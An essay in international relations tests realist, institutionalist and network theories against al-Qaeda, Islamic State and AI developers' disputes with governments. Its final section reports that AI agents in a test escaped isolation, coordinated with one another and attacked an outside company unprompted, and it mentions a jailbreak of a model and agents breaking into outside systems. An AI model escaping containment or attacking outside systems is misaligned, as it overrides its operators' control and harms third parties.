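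The test is weaker than it first appears, because a realist would also expect the United States to act as it did. It used the Council for things it could not do alone, such as closing foreign bank accounts, but kept its freedom of action elsewhere. It began bombing Afghanistan without asking for authorization, relying on its own right of self-defense, which the Council had recognized. Keohane reports that it also turned down a British request to send troops to protect relief operations. Booth and Dunne, writing only months after the attacks, thought the preference for acting alone had already prevailed.

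Keohane had also anticipated that the United States might attack Iraq without strong evidence of Iraqi involvement in terrorism against it, and without UN or NATO support. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the UN Security Council's authorization. It had spent months seeking that authorization, which suggests that its leaders valued the Council's approval, though not enough to give up the war.

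Every UN member had sent the committee at least one report on the resolution within about two years. But reporting takes little effort, and Downs and his colleagues had warned against treating this kind of compliance as proof of deep cooperation. The resolution also did not define terrorism, which let governments use their new laws against domestic opponents.

Institutionalists could thus explain part of how states reacted, but they had little to say about al-Qaeda. In Keohane's account, a non-state network causes the problem, and states working through institutions deal with it. He expected the response to strengthen states, as governments took tighter control of air travel, finance and migration. He still wanted scholars to rename their field "world politics", because they slipped back into thinking only about states when they called it "international relations".

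### Why realists would not amend the theory

Mearsheimer thought realism should remain a theory of states. In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he said that "realism has hardly anything to say about Al-Qaeda". Admirers had asked him to adjust the theory to include terrorist groups. He refused because he thought this would water it down and make it lose its "analytical bite", and because no theory can explain everything.

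He still thought realism could help indirectly. He believed bin Laden wanted to drive the United States and its European allies out of the Muslim world and install Islamic governments there, but had no plan to abolish the state system. To survive, bin Laden had to live in some state and pay attention to how others reacted to him. Someone who understands how states behave therefore knows something about the limits on such a group.

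Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to the fear that a hostile government might give terrorists a nuclear weapon, which he thought highly unlikely. If intelligence services detected the transfer, the American response would be devastating. If they did not, the government would still lose control over when and where the terrorists used the weapon, and the United States might retaliate on mere suspicion. In delegation theory's terms, no sensible principal delegates a task when it cannot limit the agent's slack and would bear the full consequences. Mearsheimer observed that Saddam Hussein had lost power because of the actions of a non-state actor he could not control, although Iraq had not worked with al-Qaeda.

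His refusal to amend the theory is reasonable, since a theory that gains a new actor after every surprise soon explains very little. But in the same interview, he, one of Waltz's leading heirs, agreed that the greatest threat then facing the United States was transnational groups acquiring nuclear weapons. This is a large gap in a theory meant to explain big and important things.

In *Terrorism* (Duck of Minerva, 2011), the strategist Patrick Porter pointed out another difficulty. Realists such as Mearsheimer argued that politicians had greatly exaggerated the terrorist threat, but also that the United States should remove its troops from the Middle East, partly because the troops provoked terrorism. Porter replied that if terrorism is a minor nuisance, it cannot be a major reason to change strategy. He suggested that terrorists remain dangerous because a successful attack tempts the victim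 into harming itself. That would resolve the tension, but it also makes a non-state actor a cause of a great power's behavior.

### The case for continuity

Waltz (2002), in *The Continuity of International Politics*, argued that the attacks had left the main features of world politics in place. The United States was still far stronger than any other state, nuclear weapons were still spreading slowly, and crises kept breaking out, most of them with some American involvement. If anything, terrorists had reinforced the imbalance of power by giving Washington a reason to spend more on its forces and station them in new places. He thought terrorists could cause terrible suffering but did not threaten the survival of a strong state. Al-Qaeda did not come close to rivaling a great power, the threshold he had set in 1979.

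Waltz kept to this view. The National Interest's *Waltz on the State of Things Today* (2011) quotes him as saying that the central question was how to contain and moderate America's use of military force. *A Study of Global Terrorism and its Implications for International Relations* (Sidhu, 2005) summarizes the British scholar Barry Buzan as saying that neorealists could fit the attacks into their theory by reading them as a consequence of having only one great power, and the response as an example of that power at work.

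Waltz was right that the attacks did not change the distribution of power, since they neither added nor removed a great power. But the United States then spent two decades fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its position as the only great power cannot explain why it chose those countries or why it began in 2001. Nuruzzaman objects that no realist had considered a war between the strongest state and a non-state organization. He also notes that in September 2002 Waltz and Mearsheimer both signed a newspaper advertisement opposing an invasion of Iraq. Their opposition does not refute a theory that was never about particular foreign policies, but it suggests that American leaders were responding to something other than the pressures realists thought they should heed.

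Ghotme (2012), in *Al-Qaeda y la política internacional*, tried to account for al-Qaeda within realism while still treating states as the primary actors. He argued that the group could not transform the state system or become a great power, but could speed up a change in the distribution of power. It did this by provoking the United States into preventive wars, which were costly and led other states to resist American dominance.

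France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq, but they formed no lasting alliance against the United States. China has done the most to narrow the gap in power with the United States, and its rapid growth began more than twenty years before the attacks. Ghotme's argument is more convincing on the cost to the United States than on its rivals' reaction. Still, the argument shows that a realist can give a non-state actor a causal role without counting it as a unit of the system.

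### The claims for networks

Other scholars thought al-Qaeda was strong because of how it was organized. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who worked with the American research institute RAND, had argued since the 1990s that the information revolution favored networks over hierarchies. *Networks and Netwars* (2001) describes three basic forms of network. In a chain, which smugglers may use, messages pass from one person to the next. In a hub network, members communicate through a central person. In an all-channel network, every member can contact every other.

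The all-channel form used to be impractical for large groups because the number of links grows much faster than the number of members. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Cheap electronic communication made that many links practical. Members could then respond to events without waiting for orders, converge on a target from several directions, and carry on after losing a leader. Arquilla and Ronfeldt concluded that hierarchies have difficulty fighting networks and that governments would have to adopt some network methods.

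Al-Qaeda in 2001 was a poor example of an all-channel network. It had a leader, committees and salaried members, and Booth and Dunne estimated that it had about 5,000 trained fighters. Bin Laden approved the September 11 plot and helped choose the men who carried it out. Ghotme also argues that al-Qaeda had a hierarchy. Its local cells had some autonomy, but the central leadership designed the decentralization and set the ideology. The group carried out its most destructive attack when it had a fairly conventional organization and a safe country to operate from.

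### What secrecy costs a network

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones challenged the network theorists in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008). They argued that much of the enthusiasm for networks came from studies of legal ones, such as groups of firms, whose members can talk openly. Members of an illegal network have to hide, which removes many of the advantages.

A secret group can't safely let everyone contact everyone, because one captured member could then betray all the others. So members know only a few colleagues, and information travels slowly and may arrive distorted. They tend to recruit relatives and old friends, whom they trust, but this limits the group's size and skills. If they admit strangers to grow, they risk admitting informers. (Copies of one AI agent might not face this problem in the same form.) Without a recognized authority, disputes can split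 the group, and local leaders may take risks that endanger everyone.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a network to learn. A cell that discovers a better method may have no safe way to tell the others, and the people who know why an operation failed are often dead or in prison. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones therefore doubted that al-Qaeda had become more dangerous when the loss of Afghanistan forced it to disperse.

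The later record mostly supports them. Bombers inspired by or linked to al-Qaeda killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 and 52 in London in 2005, but the network never repeated an attack on the scale of 2001. This evidence is not conclusive, because governments were also arresting al-Qaeda's members, killing its leaders and tightening border controls. Al-Qaeda and its branches survived bin Laden's death in 2011, however, so the network theorists were right that a dispersed group can be hard to destroy, even though it may be bad at carrying out large operations.

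### Shapiro's trade-off

Jacob Shapiro explained in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) why terrorist groups do not just choose the best structure and keep it. He treated their leaders as principals whose delegates may not do what they want. Leaders usually want a certain amount of violence against certain targets, while the people who carry it out may want more violence, choose other targets or keep some of the money. Leaders can use much the same remedies that governments use with international organizations, such as detailed instructions, reports and accounts. But the police could find any of these messages or records, so leaders have to trade control against security.

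A simple example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that a cell left to itself chooses the target its leader wants half the time, and that each check by the leader halves the remaining chance of a wrong choice. Each check also gives the police a 10 percent chance of catching the cell. With m checks, the probability that the leader gets the attack he wants is

(1 − 0.5^(m + 1)) × 0.9^m.

The leader's probability of success is 0.50 with no checks, about 0.68 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.68 with three, so he does best with two. If better policing raises the risk of each check to 20 percent, he does best with only one, and his probability of success falls to 0.60. The chance that the cell attacks a target he did not want rises from about 0.10 to 0.20. With these numbers, better policing makes the group less useful to its leader and less disciplined.

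Al-Qaeda's leaders risked their security when they wrote to members to control them. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to members in Yemen to complain about their expenses, including a new fax machine. A reporter later obtained the message on a computer looted from an al-Qaeda office in Kabul. In July 2005 Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led the Iraqi branch, to question his attacks on Shia Muslims and his public killing of hostages. American officials obtained the letter and published it that October. The letter did not give Zawahiri control over Zarqawi, whose bombers killed about 60 people, most of them civilians, at hotels in Amman that November. Many Jordanians who had sympathized with al-Qaeda then turned against it.

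### Pape's data on suicide attacks

Keohane had attributed the attackers' willingness to die partly to religious belief. The American political scientist Robert Pape gave a more political explanation in *Dying to Win* (2005), based on 315 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2003. Nearly all the attacks belonged to organized campaigns, and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, a secular group, carried out the most. Pape found that the campaigns almost always aimed to make a democracy withdraw its forces from land the attackers considered their homeland. He also judged that about half of the completed campaigns had won some concession, which gave other groups a reason to copy them.

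This explanation appealed to realists because it treated suicide terrorism largely as a response to foreign troops and gave religion a smaller part. In the passage Porter discusses, Mearsheimer cited Pape's research to argue for withdrawal. He recalled that the United States withdrew its marines from Lebanon after a suicide bomber killed 241 American service members in 1983, and that the perpetrators did not pursue the Americans afterwards.

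Scott Ashworth, Joshua Clinton, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2008 that Pape's main data included only places where suicide attacks had happened. Even if foreign troops were present in nearly all of those places, the data could not show whether troops made suicide campaigns more likely. Suppose that 20 of the world's 200 conflicts have suicide campaigns, and that foreign troops are present in 18 of those 20. If troops are present in 180 of the 200 conflicts, then suicide campaigns occur in 10 percent of the conflicts with troops (18 of 180) and 10 percent of those without (2 of 20), so the troops make no difference. If troops are present in only 36 of the 200, the figures are 50 percent (18 of 36) and about 1 percent (2 of 164), and the troops seem to matter a great deal.

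Pape replied that he had also compared occupations that led to suicide attacks with others that did not. That comparison helps show which occupations are most dangerous, such as those in which the two sides differ in religion, but it does not measure how often such attacks happen where there is no occupation. Iraq offers some evidence on this, since suicide attacks there were very rare before the 2003 invasion and extremely common afterwards. Yet the bombers killed far more Iraqis than Americans, which is hard to explain if their only aim was to make foreign troops leave.

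### Armed groups that became governments

Al-Qaeda never governed a country, but other armed groups have tried to. Islamic State, which grew out of Zarqawi's organization, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and declared a caliphate, a single state for all Muslims. It ruled millions of people in Iraq and Syria, collected taxes, ran courts and minted coins. It also rejected the state system more openly than Mearsheimer thought bin Laden did, filming its fighters as they bulldozed the barrier between the two countries.

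No government recognized Islamic State. A coalition of more than 70 members led by the United States fought it, as did Iran, Russia and the Syrian government, although several of these were enemies of one another. Holding territory brought Islamic State money and recruits, but also allowed its enemies to besiege its cities and bomb its oil wells. Booth and Dunne had observed in 2002 that modern societies are far less vulnerable to terrorists' weapons than weak states are to the weapons of modern societies. Islamic State lost its last village in March 2019.

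The Taliban ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 until the United States helped overthrow them in 2001. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with them in Doha, without the Afghan government it was supporting. The agreement uses the Taliban's name for their state, the "Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan", with a note each time that the United States does not recognize it as a state. In it, the Taliban promised to prevent al-Qaeda from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States. They took Kabul in August 2021, and an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Zawahiri, in a house there in July 2022. In July 2025 Russia became the first state to recognize the new Taliban government.

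Hayat Tahrir al-Sham grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, which had publicly broken with al-Qaeda in 2016. It governed part of northwestern Syria for several years and led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The United States had offered up to $10 million for the capture of its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who became president in January 2025. In November 2025 the Security Council removed him from its terrorism sanctions list. Days later he visited the White House, and Syria joined the coalition against Islamic State.

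These cases support realist claims about what successful armed groups want and how they behave once they get it. The Taliban and Syria's new rulers worked within existing borders, bargained with other governments and kept power, while Islamic State rejected those borders and lost its territory. Three cases cannot prove that this difference explains the outcomes, since Islamic State also attacked almost everyone at once, but they fit Mearsheimer's claim that such groups have to live within the state system.

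Realism explains less well how the groups won. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban but cared less about who ruled Afghanistan, and it eventually withdrew. Keohane and Nye had long argued that the weaker side can prevail on an issue that matters more to it. A theory limited to states also has to exclude Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in November 2024 and include it a few weeks later, though it had the same leader and many of the same fighters. The group had taken control of Damascus, and other governments then became willing to treat it as the ruler of a state.

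Recognition of this kind is closer to what Ruggie thought Waltz's theory left out, the principle by which political units count as separate and legitimate. Institutionalists can point out that Sharaa needed the Security Council to lift its sanctions on him. But the United States had lifted most of its sanctions on Syria by the summer of 2025, months before the Council voted.

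## Technology firms and AI developers as a test of the theories of the firm

American sanctions on Syria had also kept companies from other countries away, because a foreign bank that dealt with Syria risked losing access to the American financial system. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) called this power weaponized interdependence. They argued that private companies build the networks of the world economy and a few states use those networks against others. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer claimed that the largest technology companies were becoming powers in their own right. AI developers have since provided evidence for both arguments, and also test older ideas that scholars developed for copper mines and car plants.

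### Panopticons and chokepoints

Companies build centralized networks because they are cheap. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million links, while connecting them all to one hub takes 11,000. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, is such a hub for payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York competitor was developing. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the next, and a bank that left would have lost its link to the rest.

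Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit such a hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one observer can watch everyone, lets a state collect the information that passes through the hub. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records of international payments. The chokepoint effect lets a state cut others off from the hub. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union prohibited it from serving them.

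To do this, a state needs physical or legal control over the hub, and its own laws and agencies must allow it to use that control. Farrell and Newman argued that the United States and its allies could produce both effects in finance as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

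This goes beyond asymmetrical interdependence, which concerns two countries that depend on each other unequally. A government that controls a hub can badly hurt a country it hardly trades with, because that country's dealings with everyone else pass through the hub. Keohane and Nye had expected such imbalances to shrink as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman thought they would persist at least in the short to medium term, because users who want to leave a hub have to persuade many others to leave too.

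Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This wording leaves open whether the actor could be a company.

### The technopolar claim

Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in his 2021 essay "The Technopolar Moment" that the internet could make the system of territorial states a thing of the past, as he summarized it in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* He also wrote that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, in a passage quoted in Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. This stretches the word "sovereignty", which implies supreme authority. A court can order a platform to take back a user it has expelled, so the platform's authority is not supreme even on its own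 servers.

The realist Stephen Walt replied a month later that anyone betting on the future should bet on states. In the passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he pointed out that governments give corporations limited liability and legal personhood. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. Walt also wrote that people turn to governments in emergencies, not to the heads of Apple or Google.

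Walt's examples show that governments can stop companies, but they show less about whether governments can manage without them, which was Bremmer's better point. In 2025 Bremmer offered the war in Ukraine as evidence. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* recounts that Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 through its Starlink satellites, and that Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. A private citizen had thus decided whether a military operation could go ahead, though Musk has said that American sanctions prevented him from switching on the service there without Washington's approval. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under its own contract.

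By then Bremmer had changed his argument. He described a hybrid order in which technology companies shape public policy in the United States, the Communist Party directs them in China, and everyone else is caught between the two. This fits events better than his original claim but is harder to test, because a victory for either a company or its government can count as evidence that the two have fused. *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (Bremmer, August 2026) maintained that almost nobody was governing AI.

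### Data centers and the obsolescing bargain

Like one of Vernon's mines, a data center costs billions of dollars and cannot be moved, but much of the money goes on chips, which are outdated within a few years. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for chips that last five years. It earns $3 billion a year before tax, and the host government has agreed to take $1 billion of that. After two years the government considers breaking the agreement. The chips can still earn $9 billion, but the company could ship them elsewhere and recover $3 billion, so the most the government can extract is $6 billion over the remaining three years. The company will then refuse to buy new chips, leaving the government with an empty building and a large electricity connection. If the government had kept the agreement and the company had renewed the chips, the government would have collected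 the same $6 billion in six years, and more after that.

With these figures, a government gains by breaking its word if it expects to be in power for three more years, but not if it looks ten years ahead. A data center therefore falls between a mine and a car plant, whose foreign parent renews its bargaining power with each new car model.

Washington also holds part of that bargaining power, because the most advanced chips need an American export license to enter many countries. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. A Gulf government that seized an American data center would risk its next license. Vernon designed his theory for cases in which the host and home governments differ, but they are the same for most of the world's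 capacity in large clusters of AI chips. Segal reports that the United States had about 75 percent of that capacity in May 2025.

### Model weights and the government as customer

A developer's most valuable asset is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The weights fit on a few storage devices, so a company can keep copies in several countries and delete the one in a data center that a government is about to seize. A government that obtained a copy would have the current model but not the engineers who are building the next one. Theft still hurts the developer because, although it keeps its own copy, it is no longer the only seller.

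Vernon's argument may therefore work in reverse for customers. A ministry can choose among suppliers before it adopts a model, but once it has trained its staff and built its software around one supplier's model, that supplier can ask for better terms.

The US military's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some evidence on this. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from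 its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time.

The Pentagon was thus willing to give up a product it was using in combat. It could do so partly because other American companies sold competing models, an advantage most governments do not have. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, much as India had been able to exclude IBM in the 1970s, but it could not make the company accept its terms. Anthropic was still resisting them in court that September.

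Courts reached different conclusions about the two legal grounds the Pentagon had used for the designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer that keeps updating its model keeps some control over what the customer can do with it, whereas an arms manufacturer has little say over a missile after delivery. That control gives the developer a source of bargaining power that Vernon's mining companies never had.

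### The export controls of June 2026

A second dispute, with the Commerce Department, also drew in foreign governments and other companies. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards and is available only to selected users. Both were unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who repair the flaws and people who exploit them.

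Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports an administration official's account of what happened next. Another company said it had jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model.

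The letter was a type that tells a single company it needs a license, so the department did not have to write a general rule first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to both AI models and access to them as unprecedented. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. The head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

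The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer, Americans included. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown that night. It also disputed the government's reason for the order, saying that the technique it had reviewed involved asking the model to read and repair some code, and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could not compare its account with the government's, because the government had not published its letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* examined the order.

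The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met at Evian in France the following week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". A European Commission spokesman asked whether anyone could find a more trusted partner than Europe (Euronews, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron discussed options directly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wanted "trusted partners" abroad to have access to the most advanced models.

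Late in June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic offered to give federal authorities new models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

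Stopford and Strange's triangular diplomacy describes this episode well. The US government bargained with a company while allied governments complained to Washington. Dealings between companies also mattered. One company's report about another's product started the dispute, and a plan for shared industry standards helped end it. The state-centric diagram leaves out direct dealings such as Macron's talks with Amodei.

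The triangle still does not explain the terms. Anthropic recovered its models in under three weeks, and its main concession was smaller than it looks, because it already had an agreement with a Commerce Department center to test models before release. Bove suggests that the company had another reason to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. It is unclear whether the allies influenced the outcome. Lutnick credited a new evaluation of the risks, and the controls might have ended just as soon if nobody in Evian had objected.

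Weaponized interdependence explains more about why Washington could act. The United States had legal authority over the developer and, unlike in Farrell and Newman's account of the internet, a law that let officials cut foreigners off within hours. It is less clear that Washington was using this power as a weapon. Renda thought the order opened an era of weaponizing American AI against allies, but Washington demanded nothing from them in return for access, and a government trying to coerce Europe is unlikely to have wanted to cut off American customers too.

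The panopticon effect is also possible. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks, and a government with the right legal powers could ask for that data. There is no public evidence that the US government did so in this case.

Foreign governments responded to what the United States had shown it could do, whatever its intentions. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the order confirmed European fears of a "kill switch" and increased interest in sovereign AI, which a country controls itself. France had reacted similarly to the restrictions on IBM-France by launching the Plan Calcul. Segal doubts that countries outside the United States and China can achieve sovereign AI if advanced models continue to need enormous amounts of capital and energy. In that case, the hub would remain central even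 after being misused, as Farrell and Newman would expect.

### Do states still rewrite the rules?

Waltz held that states set the terms for other actors and change those terms when they no longer suit the states. In the second half of 2026, several governments tried to set or change the terms for AI developers. Some of these governments acted after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

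The European Union relied on access to its market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

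The Commission's strongest power is to bar a model, but that would be the hardest to use. If it barred a leading American model, Europeans would lose what they had complained about losing in June. A fine avoids this problem, but a company worth close to a trillion dollars may be able to pay it without changing its behavior.

American authorities used existing laws. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In November California sued OpenAI, arguing that one of the break-ins was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If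 a court agrees, developers will have a financial reason to test their models differently, even though no legislature has passed a new rule.

In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreigners through a website or app (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Washington's letter in June did nearly the reverse. Its immediate effect was to stop foreigners from using models that remained under Anthropic's control. A government can accept foreign users if its aim is to keep the technology at home, but not if it fears what those users might do.

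These measures show that governments can readily act against developers. They do not yet show that governments can decide what developers build, because by early December 2026 the European and American proceedings had produced no final decisions and the Chinese controls were still a draft. The EU's law entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce these provisions until two years later, and developers released several generations of models in between. This delay supports Bremmer's point about the speed of regulation, but his statement that almost nobody governs AI is hard to reconcile with an order that removed a leading model from the market in one evening.

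The American measures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the state is a single actor. In late June one department was restoring federal agencies' access to Mythos while another was removing Anthropic's models from its systems as a security risk. A federal judge then ruled against the Pentagon, and California brought its own case against OpenAI. A realist can say that the American state prevailed in June, but it is harder to say what it wanted from AI developers over the whole year.

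### Openly released weights

All of these governments were dealing with a company that could still change or withdraw its model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the models without the developer's help. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones. Later that month Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. In February the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek, the Chinese government and the Italian regulator had each lost some control over R1.

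Publishing a model immediately ends the obsolescing bargain over it, because the developer has handed over everything a government could have bargained for or seized. The developer is left with its next model and its engineers' skill. Kobrin's manufacturers are in a similar but less extreme position, since a published model loses almost all its value to its owner at once.

The two network effects weaken as well. If a French hospital runs a published model on its own computers, the developer does not see the questions, and no order from Washington or Beijing can turn the model off. Farrell and Newman noted that their argument does not apply to goods that have many suppliers and need no common network, and a freely copied file comes close to that. But large models need many advanced chips, which most organizations rent from cloud companies. A state with authority over the chips or the cloud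 companies still has a chokepoint, although using it affects computing in general and cannot easily single out one model.

Developers can capture some of the value of even a closed model through distillation, which means training a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the French government's advisory council on AI, judges in *Dependence Day?* that Chinese developers almost certainly caught up with American models largely through distillation. The council also reports that Fable 5 limited its own performance when users seemed to be attempting distillation. If distillation remains this effective, a government that cuts others off from the best model may gain months of advantage rather than years.

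Governments can still regulate model weights that have not yet been published. China's draft rules would exempt technology that is already public, since nobody can recall a published file, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The simplified licensing suggests that Beijing sees an advantage in having other countries build on Chinese models, which a state-centric theorist would count as an ordinary reason to sponsor a national industry. A government that wants to restrict a published model has to bargain with the companies that host it or with its own citizens who use it, so triangular diplomacy continues, with hosting companies in the developer's place.

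### Ordinary multinationals?

Gilpin would have recognized most of what happened to AI developers in 2025 and 2026. They have headquarters in one country and obey its courts, and they expanded abroad under the protection of a powerful home government, which then used them for its own purposes. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, in an interview summarized by GZERO Media (2026), warned that officials could partly nationalize a company that took the wrong step, or ruin it by labeling it a supply chain risk. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* goes further, arguing that states are now capturing the companies whose technology has become critical. Capture is too strong a word for the American cases, in which Anthropic refused one department's terms and sued, but nothing in them suggests that any company was beyond the government's reach.

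The case on the other side often starts with money. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in 2025. The first figure covers a whole industry, however, and the second excludes defense research. The comparison also measures size rather than political influence, as did the old comparisons of corporate sales with national product.

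Segal argues more convincingly that developers understand their models better than regulators do, so governments may miss both sudden advances and serious weaknesses. Oil companies once had a similar advantage, and Kobrin thought it faded as officials in host countries learned the business. Oil fields change slowly enough for officials to catch up. Officials who have learned to assess one AI model may have to start again with another a few months later, and the people best able to teach them work for the developers. In June the Commerce Department had the legal power to shut down two models in an evening, but according to one of its officials, it acted because another company had reported a problem.

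## AI agents that act across borders as a test of the theories of actors

In June 2026, American officials worried about what people might do with Anthropic's models. In July, AI agents undergoing tests attacked organizations that were not part of those tests, without being told to. Theorists now have to consider whether to count the agents themselves as actors in world politics, which few scholars had done before.

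### How scholars have placed AI

Most scholars of international relations treat AI as something that states use. Ingvild Bode, in *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), reviewed their work and found four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most of these scholars relied on established concepts. Strategy scholars, for example, asked whether a lead in AI would upset the balance of power, and generally saw no need for new concepts to answer that.

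Bode observed that students of strategy tend to think of technology either as a neutral tool that actors use for their own ends or as something that develops by its own logic, so that actors can only adapt to it. Neither view treats an AI system as an actor. A smaller body of newer research goes further, partly by asking who the relevant actors are.

A forum in the journal *International Studies Review* was also cautious. In its introduction, *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari judged that AI seemed to widen existing gaps and sharpen existing rivalries more than it disrupted the international system, because most of those likely to benefit from it were already dominant. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, likewise called realism a useful starting point, citing its concept of the security dilemma, in which one state's new weapons frighten others into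 arming. These were reasonable judgments about systems that sorted data, recognized targets or wrote text for a human user.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, proposed counting some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They argued that regulators compare AI to a product, then to infrastructure, then to a platform, and that each comparison brings rules that conflict with those from the others. They called their claim "functional, not ontological", meaning that some AI systems make important decisions, coordinate activity on a large scale and limit people's choices. They did not claim that AI systems are persons or have experiences. Scholars already treat states and companies as actors without supposing that they have minds.

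That comparison is fair, but the examples are weaker. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out trades. A bank that lets a model refuse loans chose the model and can replace it, so the refusals carry out the bank's policy. Like Strange's definition of power, this one counts effects whether or not anyone intended them. The term "AI" also covers rival companies' systems that have no common policy, much as "non-state actor" covers both oil companies and terrorists. Agents that depart from what their operators want would be better examples, and several agents did so in 2026.

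### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by launching tens of thousands of AI agents, each with its own task. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models and data.

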